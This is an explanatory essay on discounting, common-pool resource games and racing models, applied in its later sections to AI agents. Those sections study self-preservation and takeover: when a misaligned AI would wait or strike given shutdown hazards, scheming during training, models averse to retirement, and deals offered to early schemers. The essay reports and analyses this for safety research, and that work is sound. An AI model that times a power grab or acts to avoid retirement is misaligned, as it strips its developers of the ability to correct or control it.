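*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) developed a standard model of this problem at a time when countries often disputed fishing rights. Two countries fish the same waters. Each season both decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish breed. If the remaining stock is y, the next season starts with y^α, where α is between 0 and 1. An unfished stock settles at 1. With α = 0.96, a stock of 0.5 grows to 0.514 by the next season. Each country gets utility log c from a catch of c, and discounts future utility by a factor of β per season.

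*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) solves the model for any number of users N. In the equilibrium it finds, each user always takes the same share w of the current stock, so the share left after everyone has fished is s = 1 − Nw.

We can find s by asking whether a user would gain by leaving one more small unit of fish in the water. Call this season's stock x and next season's x′. The user's catch is wx, so giving up the unit costs it 1/(wx) in utility. The unit raises next season's stock by αx′/(sx). The other users take their usual share of this increase, (N − 1)w, and our user can take all the rest without affecting any later season. Each extra unit is then worth 1/(wx′) to it, so the benefit in today's terms is

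β · [1 − (N − 1)w] · αx′/(sx) · 1/(wx′).

In equilibrium the cost equals the benefit. Setting them equal and cancelling leaves

s = αβ · [1 − (N − 1)w].

For a lone owner the bracket is 1, so the owner leaves the share αβ. For several users, replacing w with (1 − s)/N and solving gives

s = αβ / (N − (N − 1)αβ).

The table uses α = 0.96 and a discount rate of about 1% a season, so αβ = 0.95. The third column gives the discount rate at which a lone owner would leave the same share.

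| Users | Share left each season | Lone owner's discount rate for the same share | Long-run stock, compared with an unfished one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% | 29% |
| 2 | 90% | 6% | 9% |
| 10 | 66% | 47% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 16% | 500% | practically 0 |

Ten patient users therefore treat the stock as one very impatient owner would. They also do badly by their own standards, because their combined long-run catch is less than a thousandth of a lone patient owner's.

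The bracket in the equation for s explains why. With ten users, the other nine take 31% of next season's stock, so each user can expect to lose 31% of anything it leaves to grow. Its catch is the same as if it faced a 31% chance of losing everything it left. All ten still weight the next season at 99% of this one, but their effective discount factor is only 0.99 × 0.69, or about 0.68.

Removing the competition would reveal the difference between the ten patient users and the impatient owner. If nine of the ten users went away, the last one would start leaving 95% of the stock, while the impatient owner would still leave 66%.

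### Users with no time preference at all

Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, study a stock that doesn't regrow, such as limited groundwater. A lone owner with no pure time preference has no best plan for using it. Like the immortal agent that never collects its reward, the owner can always do better by taking longer to use up the stock, at least if extra consumption loses its value slowly enough.

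Adding a rival can solve this problem. Mitra and Sorger show that two or more users who don't discount at all can have an equilibrium in which each extracts a fixed share of the stock in every period. They write that competition "can somehow compensate for lack of time-preference". Suppose γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses value, is 1/3, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility. Mitra and Sorger's equations then imply that two users take 76% of the remaining stock in each period, and three users take 95%. Two users can have an equilibrium even if they give each period up to about 6% more weight than the one before.

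This result without discounting requires γ to be below (N − 1)/N, so it doesn't cover logarithmic utility. But it shows that caring about the future isn't always enough to make a group of agents conserve a shared resource, since these users care about all periods equally and still exhaust most of the stock almost at once.

### What would make the users hold back?

A single user can do little to prevent overuse. If one of a hundred users in the fishery stopped fishing and the others carried on, the share of fish left each season would rise only from 16.0% to 16.8%. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025) notes that overuse is a particularly serious risk when individuals believe their own influence is negligible.

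Users who meet season after season can threaten each other. *The Great Fish War* (1982), which shares its main title with Levhari and Mirman's earlier paper, analyses when a credible threat of retaliation can enforce restraint. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, gives conditions under which strategies that respond to past behaviour lead to efficient use of the stock.

Suppose the ten users in the example agree to leave 95% of the stock, so that each catches 0.5%. A cheat would do best to take 4.8%, almost ten times its quota. If the others responded by returning permanently to the uncoordinated catch, cheating would benefit only users with a discount factor below about 0.74. Users with a factor of 0.99 would lose far more than they gained. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Restraint also requires that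 each user can find out what the others caught.

Without retaliation, a user would rather stay outside an agreement that the others keep. *Fish Wars* extends the model to countries that form coalitions. A coalition that maximizes its members' total utility chooses the same combined catch as a single user would. If one of ten cooperating users leaves, the stock in effect has two users, the leaver and the remaining nine, and each side takes 4.8% a season. The stock shrinks, but the leaver's long-run catch is about three times what it was inside the coalition. Every member has the same incentive to leave, so the agreement lasts only if it is binding or the others punish those who leave.

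How hard AI agents fish a shared stock depends on the number of competing goals among them, not the number of agents. A thousand copies of an AI system would fish like a lone owner if they all wanted to maximize the group's total utility. Ten copies that each cared only about their own catch would fish like ten rivals, even with identical code.

### The race to the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes space colonization in which each resource goes to whoever reaches it first, unlike in the fishery, where everyone can return to the stock next season. Colonists spread by sending out seeds, small spacecraft that can build a colony. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star and its planets, and turns what it finds there into useful capital. Later the colony launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, because the seeds at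 the front travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Some colonists may want to build lasting cities and others only to move on. But those who move on fastest reach the next empty oases first, and if their descendants behave the same way, they will reach the later ones first too. After enough generations, the leading edge contains only colonists who use the fastest strategy that can sustain itself.

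Hanson writes this as a maximisation problem. Let x be the distance between one landing and the next, and T the time between them. The strategy at the leading edge maximises x/T, subject to the constraint that each colony founds at least one new colony on average. At the maximum, each colony founds exactly one on average. If it could found two, it could give up the surplus to spread a little faster, for instance by launching earlier or sending its seeds further.

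An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a colony's use of resources. Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light and that accidents destroy half of them every 5 light-years. A colony takes 20 years to set itself up, and it could then launch one seed. The number it could launch doubles every 8 years until year 100 and every 20 years after that. Each doubling lets the colony send its seeds another 5 light-years and still have one survive on average.

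| Strategy | Seeds launched | Distance | Flight time | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in year 60 | 32 | 25 light-years | 50 years | 22.7% |
| Launch in year 100 | 1,024 | 50 light-years | 100 years | 25.0% |
| Launch in year 100, spend half on other things | 512 | 45 light-years | 90 years | 23.7% |
| Launch in year 300 | about 1 million | 100 light-years | 200 years | 20.0% |

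The fastest strategy is to launch in year 100, exactly when growth slows. Colonists who leave in year 60 are slower because they have so few seeds that they must make short hops. Hanson proves more generally that if seeds face a constant risk per unit of distance, leading-edge colonists never launch before local growth begins to slow. So even an extreme race can reward some investment, as long as it pays off quickly.

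The race doesn't reward using resources for anything except seeds. Colonists who keep half their resources for other purposes lose only about 5% of their speed, but at a distance of 100,000 light-years they arrive 22,000 years after the fastest colonists and find the good oases taken. Colonies therefore make seeds from everything they can convert quickly. They leave resources that take too long to exploit, because colonists at the front would fall behind if they stopped for them. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

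*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes how colonists live when competition rewards haste. Those at the front have few luxuries, grow their colonies as fast as possible, and ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left.

Once the wave of colonisation has settled into a stable pattern, though, Hanson finds that these colonists have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the wave. They value a colony by its distance from the front, not by its date, so a new colony at the front in a million years is worth as much to them as one at the front today. But a colony at a given place is worth less to them if it arrives later, because the front will have moved on by then.

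### How much can enforcement change?

Hanson's assumption about property applies only to empty oases. In the 2008 chapter he argues that a developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to invade it, so settlers who stay behind the front can keep what they hold. Selection at the front works only weakly against leaving a few settlers behind, because those settlers need a tiny fraction of a colony's resources, and their descendants could eventually fill the region. They can plan for the very long term, as savers with secure property can. But they start with whatever the racers didn't use, and which settlers keep a region depends mostly on who left people there when the front passed.

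If every star had a recognised owner before the first colonists left, and those claims were enforced, nobody would gain a star by getting there early, and an owner could leave its star alone for a billion years. Hanson thinks a strong and stable central government could in principle keep colonisation slow, but it would have to start while the economy around Earth was still growing or innovating rapidly. During that period, it could send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who broke away. Once growth and innovation slow down, the pursuers have no better technology than the colonists, and they can't exceed the speed of light, so a large enough head start is permanent.

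Enforcement might also be regional. In March 1998, on a mailing list where Hanson had announced the paper, Wei Dai asked whether competing regions would need to hurry only at their borders, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said somebody would have to work out a model to see. If only the borders require haste, the amount of haste depends on how much space lies near a border, and a few large powers would waste less than many small ones.

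The race also needs many generations to weed out slower strategies. In the example with 50-light-year hops, colonists land about 2,000 times while crossing 100,000 light-years. *Space races* contrasts this with a model of long-range settlement that needs few generations and limited resources, so evolutionary pressure has less opportunity to act. Hanson rules this out by assuming that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. He claims only that his assumptions together have at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

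### Farmers and sheriffs

In both the fishery and the colonisation race, agents compete to take things. A rival can also demand payment under threat, and in that case an agent may do better if it cares less about the future. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Impatience*, show this in a game between farmers and sheriffs. Everyone starts a round with one bushel of wheat. Members of the population then meet at random, and when a farmer meets a sheriff, they play as follows:

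1. The sheriff sees the farmer's discount factor, spends some of its wheat on the means to punish, and demands a payment.
2. The farmer sees the demand, plants some of its own wheat and decides how much to pay.
3. In the next period the farmer brings in its harvest and makes the payment. Its harvest includes a bonus from dealing with the sheriff, who might provide protection, for example.
4. If the payment is less than the demand, the sheriff punishes the farmer one period later.

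Write δ for the farmer's discount factor and P for the damage from the punishment. The farmer's payoff is

1 − planting + δ · (harvest − payment) − δ² · P,

where the last term applies only if it pays too little. The sheriff's payoff is 1, minus what it spends on the means to punish, plus the discounted payment. A farmer who doesn't meet a sheriff plants and harvests without the bonus, and a sheriff who doesn't meet a farmer simply eats its bushel.

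Paying a demand of d costs the farmer δd, and refusing costs it δ²P, so the farmer pays only if d is at most δP. A farmer with a discount factor of 1 will pay up to the full damage P, while one with a factor of 0.5 will pay up to half of it. The sheriff knows this, so it demands less from an impatient farmer. It also spends less on the means to punish, since each unit of punishment brings in less.

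Evolution in this model rewards total wheat without discounting, so impatience puts farmers at a disadvantage by making them plant too little. Whether the smaller demands make up for the smaller harvests depends on how often farmers meet sheriffs.

In one version, planting k yields a harvest of √k, spending k on punishment causes damage of 2√k, and each meeting adds 4 to the farmer's harvest. A farmer then plants δ²/4. A fully patient sheriff spends δ² on the means to punish and demands 2δ². In the table, one person in 16 is a sheriff.

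| Farmer's discount factor | Harvest minus planting, without the bonus | Sheriff's demand | Farmer's average wheat per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.375 |
| 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 1.417 |
| 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.375 |

When one person in 16 is a sheriff, farmers with a discount factor of 2/3 do best. The best factor would be 1 with no sheriffs and 1/3 if one person in four were a sheriff. At one in 16, sheriffs also average 1.417, so neither group grows at the other's expense. Using an approximation in which the farmers' discount factors stay close together, Levine and colleagues prove that a stable balance of this kind exists whenever the bonus is large enough.

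Sheriffs, by contrast, evolve toward patience. A patient sheriff spends more on the means to punish and can demand more, and no farmer responds in a way that makes this unprofitable. Against a fully patient farmer, a sheriff with a discount factor of 1 ends up with 2 bushels, while one with a factor of 0.5 ends up with 1.75.

### Why the outcome wastes wheat

A payment only moves wheat from one person to another, but the wheat that sheriffs spend on the means to punish is lost to both. The population as a whole would do best with completely impatient sheriffs, who would spend nothing on threats, and completely patient farmers, who would plant the right amount. Evolution instead makes sheriffs more patient and farmers less patient.

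In the example, correcting the discount factors without changing the number of sheriffs would raise average wheat from 1.42 to 1.47. The larger loss comes from having too few sheriffs. Every meeting between a farmer and a sheriff creates a bonus of 4, but the sheriff can get a share only through costly threats, which keeps the number of sheriffs too low. If 47% of people were sheriffs and the discount factors were also correct, the average would be 2.13.

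In *Evolving to the Impatience Trap*, an earlier version of the paper, Levine, Modica and colleagues (2011) suggest reading the farmers as sellers who may cheat and the sheriffs as buyers who can retaliate. A market can then get stuck with too many sellers who care little about later retaliation and too few buyers who find it worthwhile to deal with them.

Impatience can be an advantage outside the farmer–sheriff game too. Levine and colleagues cite a study of the oil cartel OPEC, in which less patient members need a larger share of the profits to stay in the agreement. But the advantage depends on how the bargaining works. Delay hurts the patient side in the farmer–sheriff game because it weakens the threat, whereas in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model it hurts the impatient side more, so patience is a strength.

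The result also depends on two details of the game. First, the sheriff must be able to observe how patient the farmer is. Otherwise, impatience doesn't reduce the sheriff's demands, and the farmers who plant the most profitable amount win. The 2011 version avoids the need for direct observation by letting sheriffs infer a farmer's patience from what its parents did. Second, the punishment must come after the payment is due. If both came in the same period, farmers would discount them equally, and their patience wouldn't affect how much they were willing to pay.

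Software might meet the first condition more easily than people do, because a rival with access to an agent's code, or to the record of an earlier copy, could learn a good deal about the agent's discount rate. Whether the second condition holds depends on the threat, since a rival that could do damage immediately would have no reason to go easy on impatient agents.

### Does haste show that an agent doesn't care about the future?

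A defender of the argument from goals can accept everything about the fishery. The ten users still cared about later seasons, but they took too much because they couldn't rely on each other. A binding agreement to leave 95% of the stock would make them act like a patient owner without changing anyone's values. The more they care about later seasons, the more such an agreement is worth to them. So if AI agents rush to grab computing power before their rivals do, we can infer little from this about how they value the future.

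The same defence works for a colonist who wants to fill the galaxy with hospitals. It builds none on the way because stopping to build would let rivals take the sites it needs. If everyone else agreed to divide up the stars and travel slowly, it would have good reason to join the agreement.

But this defence weakens as the race goes on. Selection acts only on behaviour, so a colonist who valued speed for its own sake would do just as well as the hospital builder, and would have no reason to sign an agreement to slow down. Hanson expects colonists at the leading edge to end up valuing mainly whatever keeps them there. An agreement therefore has the best chance early on, while it can still be enforced and most potential signatories want something other than speed.

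In the farmer–sheriff game, the values themselves have changed. A farmer with a discount factor of 2/3 plants only 1/9 of a bushel, even in rounds when it meets no sheriff, although planting 1/4 would give it more wheat. If an agreement abolished all threats, the farmers would keep what they had been handing over, but they would still plant too little because they care less about the next period.

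Once the threats ended, selection would favour patient farmers, but slowly, since a fully patient farmer gains only 0.028 bushels a round over the others. If 1% of farmers were fully patient at that point, they would take about 165 units of the model's time to become half of all farmers, according to its population equations. Impatient farmers care less about later punishment, which makes them harder to extort but also harder to hold to an agreement that relies on such punishment.

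Some agents may have a better defence against threats than impatience. If a patient farmer could prove in advance that it would refuse every demand, the sheriff would have no reason to spend anything on punishing it. The farmer would plant the right amount and keep the whole bonus. With one sheriff in 16, it would average 1.5 bushels a round, compared with 1.417 for the best of the impatient farmers. Impatience helps in this game only because it makes refusal believable, and an AI agent whose code others could inspect might achieve that while staying patient.

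Sheriffs could counter this by fixing their spending and their demands before they know which farmer they will meet. Levine and colleagues point out in the 2011 version that sheriffs would then stop responding to impatience. A farmer that always refuses would suffer the punishment, and an impatient one would lose its discount.

So threats can select for agents with a real time preference, but only if rivals can see that preference, adjust their demands to it and punish with a delay. The agents must also have no better way to commit themselves. An agent that became impatient in this way would be hard to extort, and also hard to deter with a fine or a court case that took years.

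## Uncertain survival: whether a patient agent should wait or act

An agent with no rivals can still lose its chance, because its operators may switch it off, retrain it or replace it while it waits. A constant hazard affects its choices in the same way as a pure time preference, as Tannira and Bettencourt pointed out. With a hazard rate of h a year, the agent lasts t years with probability e^(−ht). If it also has a pure time preference of ρ, the weight on a reward that it can collect only if it survives is

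e^(−ρt) · e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t),

so only the sum of the two affects its choices.

*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) applied this reasoning to people who don't know how long they will live. According to the summary in *A life cycle overlapping generations model*, Yaari found that people who may die discount future satisfaction more heavily.

Yaari's consumer discounts future consumption for the risk of death because he can't enjoy it once he is dead. An AI with goals about the world is different, because those goals can still be met after it is deleted. If it wants paperclips, for example, a factory it built can keep making them. Such an AI should discount the factory's output for the risk that somebody closes the factory, but should discount for the risk of its own deletion only where the output depends on the AI still running.

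### When the agent doesn't know the hazard

An agent may not know how much danger it is in. Suppose it thinks its hazard rate is constant and equally likely to be 50% or 1% a year. Its chance of surviving t years is then the average of e^(−0.5t) and e^(−0.01t).

| Years ahead | Chance of lasting that long | Average yearly rate this implies | Rate at that point, if the agent is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
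| 1 | 80% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 52% | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 46% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 18% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The rates fall because an agent with a high hazard is unlikely to last long. If the agent is still running after ten years, it can be 99% sure that its hazard is 1%. It is therefore impatient about the near future and patient about the far future. For example, it would prefer 10 units now to 12 in a year, but 12 units in year 11 to 10 in year 10.

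Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proves the general result for uncertain interest rates. He wanted to know how to value environmental projects whose effects last for centuries. His central point is that we should average the discount factors, not the discount rates. Averaging the two rates in the example would give a permanent rate of 25.5% a year, leaving a reward a century away with less than a hundred-billionth of its value. Averaging the factors leaves it with 18%. Over long delays, the possibility of a high rate halves the reward's value once, and the value then declines at the low rate.

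Weitzman also derives how quickly the rate falls. Let R(t) be the rate at time t, rⱼ the rate in scenario j, and wⱼ the share of the average discount factor that scenario j contributes. If the rate in each scenario is constant,

dR/dt = −Σ wⱼ(rⱼ − R)².

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the possible rates, so the more uncertain the agent is, the faster its rate falls. In the example, the rate starts at 25.5% and initially falls by 6 percentage points a year.

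Economists later argued about whether to average interest rates in this way, but it is correct for survival, because the chance of lasting a century is the average of the chances under the two hazards. The result does require the hazard to persist. If a new coin toss each year set the hazard at either 50% or 1%, the agent would have an 80% chance of surviving each year, and the rate would stay at 22.5% at all delays.

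If the agent considers a whole range of hazards, the result can be the hyperbolic curve that often fits people's choices. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, shows that this happens when the probability of each hazard rate falls exponentially as the rate rises. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the formula. If the average hazard is α, it amounts to

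∫ (1/α)e^(−h/α) · e^(−ht) dh = 1/(1 + αt),

where the integral runs over all hazards from zero upwards. An agent with no pure time preference can therefore produce the curve that psychologists associate with impulsive people.

However, the agent need not change its mind over time as hyperbolic discounters do. After surviving for s years, it lowers its estimate of the average hazard from α to α/(1 + αs). If α is 5% a year, twenty years of survival lower the estimate to 2.5% a year. This learning keeps the agent's plans consistent. If α is 1 per day, the agent behaves, without editing its values, exactly as Miller and Yampolskiy's hyperbolic discounter does after editing its own.

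Long survival can also mean that an agent is more likely to end soon. People's risk of death rises with age, and a model in public use may be safe for a year and then face almost certain replacement when its successor is ready. Such an agent becomes less patient as its replacement approaches.

### Decades of waiting or an early attempt

The choice between waiting and acting matters most for a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Suppose such an AI could achieve more by taking power from people, but would probably fail if it tried today.

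In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, Yampolskiy thinks such an AI might wait a very long time before acting openly. It might be functionally immortal, so waiting decades might not matter to it. It could gather resources and trust while people came to depend on it for infrastructure, security and the economy. By the time it acted openly, they could no longer resist.

He supports this partly by noting that biologists and economists often treat patience as a mark of intelligence. That is weak support if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right. Immortality doesn't settle the matter either, because an AI's developers can delete it at any time.

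Some participants in online discussions argue the opposite, that waiting may be too risky for a misaligned AI. Further training could replace its goal with another. If both goals were unintelligible to its developers, the change would hardly matter to them, but it could be a catastrophe for the AI. The company might also drop the model because a better one appeared or the management changed. An AI in this position might try to take over early and with poor preparation, so the first attempt could come from a less capable system than people expect. Others reply that an AI with little chance of success would have better options than trying to take over, such as offering to trade.

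*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. The conditions that would make this worthwhile also apply to waiting. The AI's goals must survive training well enough for it to want its later self to have power, and they must then last until an opportunity comes. Carlsmith imagines three models trained a year apart, of which only the last could escape human control. The first gains nothing by waiting unless it can influence the last one's goals or the last one happens to have similar goals.

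The opportunity must also come within the AI's goal horizon. A model whose goal is to collect gold coins over the next six months has no reason to prepare for a chance that is a year away. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes assume too readily that AIs will care equally about all times. But he adds that the horizon need not be very long if fast AI progress brings the opportunity closer.

Even an attempt that overthrows human control might leave the AI with little. If many AIs with different goals took part, some might get no share of the power. The AI must also compare what it can expect from waiting with what it could get by pursuing its goal today. In Carlsmith's example, a model can make a dozen paperclips before its developers notice and modify it, or 10^70 if it eventually takes power. If each paperclip counts equally, even a tiny chance of success justifies waiting. A model that only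 wants there to be at least one paperclip should make it now.

### How long to wait

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that an AI can make one attempt, that failure is final, and that its chance of success after waiting t months is 1 − e^(−kt). The chance starts at zero and rises towards 1, faster if k is larger. The AI faces a constant hazard of h a month, so its chance of both surviving to month t and then succeeding is

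e^(−ht) · (1 − e^(−kt)).

This is largest when another month of waiting would raise the chance of success by the same percentage as it lowers the chance of survival. Setting the derivative to zero gives

e^(kt) = 1 + k/h, so t = ln(1 + k/h)/k.

The AI follows the rule that Tannira and Bettencourt derive for growing rewards, but with the hazard h replacing the discount rate. If it survives to make the attempt, it succeeds with probability k/(k + h).

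| Hazard per month | Best wait if k = 0.1 | Chance of success at that point | Chance of surviving and succeeding | Best wait if k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46 months | 99% | 95% | 240 months |
| 0.01 | 24 months | 91% | 72% | 69 months |
| 0.1 | 7 months | 50% | 25% | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 1.8 months | 17% | 7% | 2 months |

With k at 0.1, even an AI that faces almost no risk of being lost waits less than four years, because by then it has little left to gain from waiting. To wait for 20 years, as Yampolskiy suggests it might, it needs both a very low hazard and a chance of success that improves slowly. The top right corner of the table shows such a case, where the AI has about a 1% chance of being lost each year and would need almost six years to reach an even chance of success. His scenario is therefore more plausible if power over society takes decades to build than if AI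 abilities improve quickly.

Faster AI progress might raise both k and h, since the AI's chances would improve faster and its successors would arrive sooner. If both double, the best waiting time halves and the AI's chance of success when it acts stays the same.

Pure time preference, ρ, adds to the hazard, h, so the formula for the wait becomes ln(1 + k/(h + ρ))/k. With k at 0.1 and a hazard of 0.01 a month, an ordinary discount rate of 5% a year only cuts the wait from 24 months to 21. A pure time preference of 9% a month would cut it to 7 months, the same as for an AI that cares equally about all dates and faces a hazard of 0.1 a month.

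Both AIs would act in month 7, but their developers could distinguish them by reducing the hazard to 0.001 a month for both. The AI that was hurrying because it might not survive would then wait 46 months, while the one with the time preference would still wait only about 7.

Uncertainty about the hazard favours waiting longer than the average hazard would suggest. Suppose the AI thinks that its hazard is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01 a month, with k at 0.1. Its best plan is to wait 24 months, as if the hazard were certainly low, whereas it would act after 3.3 months if it used the average hazard. If the hazard is high, the AI will probably lose whatever it does, so it does better to plan for the low hazard, which gives it a good chance. It switches to acting within about three months only if it gives the low hazard a probability below about 11%.

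### What the calculation leaves out

The model's biggest omission is the option of never acting. It gives no value to life under human control, so the AI always makes an attempt if it lasts long enough. Suppose instead that success is worth 1 to the AI, failure 0, and continuing peacefully 0.1. It should then never make an attempt with less than a 10% chance of success, and if its chance levels off at 5%, it should never act. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people. Many of them could pursue their goals better as president, but few run, because running is costly and they would probably lose.

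The value of success doesn't appear in the formula either. Doubling it doubles the expected value of acting on any date, so a more ambitious AI waits just as long. But if the AI has something to lose, ambition affects whether an attempt is worthwhile, which is why Carlsmith includes it among his conditions.

If the developers' defences improve faster than the AI's abilities, its chance of success falls over time, and it should act at once or not at all. A rival AI might also seize control first, which adds to the hazard much as racing does when resources are shared. The hazard may also be concentrated on a known date. If an AI that would otherwise wait 24 months knows that its developers will replace it after 18, it does best to act just before then, when its chance of success is 83%.

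Retraining may damage a goal without destroying it. Carlsmith considers a paperclip maximiser that training turns into a maximiser of blue paperclips. The retrained AI would waste some resources on paint, but the original would still much rather see it succeed than an AI whose goal had nothing to do with paperclips. If each month of training reduces the value of later success by 10%, this affects timing about as much as a hazard of 0.1 a month. An AI that doesn't mind changes to its goals has no such reason to hurry.

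The calculation also assumes that the AI can estimate k and h and acts on the result. Early systems capable of an attempt might be good at modelling the world but poor at reasoning about their own future selves, so some might act too soon and others wait too long.

### What happens if people make the AI safer

If developers reduce the hazard, a misaligned AI has less reason to hurry, but the table shows that it also becomes more likely to take power. Reducing the hazard from 0.5 to 0.01 a month raises the AI's overall chance of taking power from 7% to 72%. The same reduction cuts the share of such AIs that would try and fail from a third to 7%. Failed attempts may do damage, but they also warn people.

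A safer existence for the AI is therefore good for people only if it gives the AI something it would not want to risk, or if people use the extra time to improve their defences. Measures that protect an AI's interests without any attempt on its part can give it something to lose. An AI that expects to get some of what it wants under human control has a reason not to act, which the simple model leaves out.

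### Keeping a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model again, so a company that withdraws a model but stores its weights has not irreversibly destroyed it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models it uses significantly within the company from then on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs.

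Anthropic promises to store its retired models, but not to keep them in use. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company still has to retire old models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available, although it lists risks to AI safety among the downsides of doing so. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, the company made an exception and kept Opus 3 available, but made no similar commitment for future models.

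How much storage helps depends on the model's goal and its time preference. A model with no pure time preference loses nothing from a pause of 50 years if it can achieve its goal just as well afterwards. If half of the withdrawals it might face would be pauses of this kind, its hazard falls from 0.1 a month to 0.05, and its best wait rises from 7 months to 11. A model with a pure time preference of 5% a year would lose 92% of the goal's value during the pause, so storage would hardly help it. Storage also wouldn't help a model whose only goal was to take power, if far more capable systems would exist by the time it was restored.

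This question became topical in August 2026, after OpenAI stopped running one of the models involved in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some commentators worried that future models would learn to aim for a large gain if they misbehaved at all, as rebels do when even a small offence is punished by death. *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior* answers that companies withdraw almost every model soon anyway. The median model from OpenAI or Anthropic has stayed in public use for about a year and a half, and versions used only in research disappear sooner. OpenAI also kept the model's weights. If a model's values concern the actual world, nearly everything it could gain is in futures where people avoid building a hostile superintelligence, provided that they still have its weights then.

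The answer is convincing for a patient model whose goals people might one day be willing to serve, but a model whose goals nobody would serve has less to gain from being stored. If withdrawal were permanent and happened at random, a median of 18 months in use would correspond to a hazard of about 0.04 a month. With k at 0.1, a model would then act after about 13 months. Companies can also change this hazard for their own reasons. For example, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause may keep existing models in use for longer.

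A model might also object to retirement itself. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) writes that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, and that newer ones are much less so. She suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. A model's answers to questions about its retirement are weak evidence of what it would do to prevent it. But if the aversion guides a model's behaviour, storing the weights may not remove its reason to act.

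### Successors with similar goals

Replacement also matters less to a model if its successor wants the same things. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of taking power now and expects a later model to have a 50% chance. If it values the later model's success only a tenth as much as its own, leaving the attempt to that model is still worth as much to it as a 5% chance of succeeding itself. It should therefore wait, even if it won't survive to make an attempt later.

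Carlsmith finds this possibility especially worrying. He expects a model's values to be much closer by default to those of a later model from the same developer than to a typical human's, because companies train their models in similar ways. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons for doubt. If misaligned models' goals are more like random draws from all the goals compatible with good performance, two generations are unlikely to share them. A model that cares about itself in particular gains nothing from a successor that cares about its own interests instead. Developers could also change the training data between generations to make shared goals less likely.

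The early model might instead hope that a grateful successor would reward it. Redwood Research thinks this is generally less promising than a deal with people, since the successor doesn't exist yet and can't agree to anything in advance.

### Offers of payment

Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, proposes that developers offer such deals to early models. The proposal is for models that have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and can expect more capable models to make them obsolete. In return for payment, a model would reveal that it was misaligned, stop undermining safety research and help make later models safe. The developer would donate money to a foundation to further the model's goals. Most of it would stay invested until society was stable and people had the tools to check whether the model had done what it agreed to do.

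Patience makes such a deal possible. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting everything it wants by making an attempt now. Its developer offers it 4% as much in 15 years, and the model thinks there is a 50% chance the developer will deliver. If the model has no pure time preference, it values the offer at 2% of everything it wants and accepts. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, the offer is worth only 0.94%, so it prefers to make the attempt. Redwood Research notes that delayed compensation doesn't work for an AI with a strong preference for using its resources now.

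The risk of shutdown matters less for this decision than for the decision to wait for power. If the foundation can spend the money on the model's goals without the model's help, the model doesn't need to be running in 15 years. A model that hurries only because it expects its developers to replace it should therefore accept delayed payment, while one that cares less about later years may refuse.

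The harder problem is getting a model to trust that it will be paid. An AI isn't a legal person and can't sue a company that doesn't pay, so trustees would have to make contracts on its behalf. Developers can offer more to make up for the model's doubts, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous offer may look like a trick. It recommends immediate payment where a model can immediately demonstrate better behaviour, partly to build a record of kept promises. Prompt payments would also suit impatient models.

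## Limited foresight: why a patient agent may act as if it were impatient

Suppose an AI has no rivals, expects to keep running and values rewards equally whenever they arrive. It may still choose a small reward now over a larger one later, because it can't tell how large the later one will be. Forecasts of the next decade are usually less reliable than forecasts of next week, so a sensible agent gives them less weight, which looks like discounting to an outside observer.

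### How noisy forecasts produce a discount curve

In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) study agents with no pure time preference who see the future imperfectly. Before choosing, an agent simulates each option and gets an estimate s of its true value u. The estimate is right on average but contains random noise, with a variance σ²t that grows in proportion to the delay t. The agent also knows from experience how good options of this kind tend to be. Suppose their values have mean zero and variance V.

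To make the best guess, the agent weights each source of information by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The simulation has a precision of 1/(σ²t) and the agent's experience one of 1/V. Since the average from experience is zero, the best guess is

s · [1/(σ²t)] / [1/(σ²t) + 1/V] = s/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/V.

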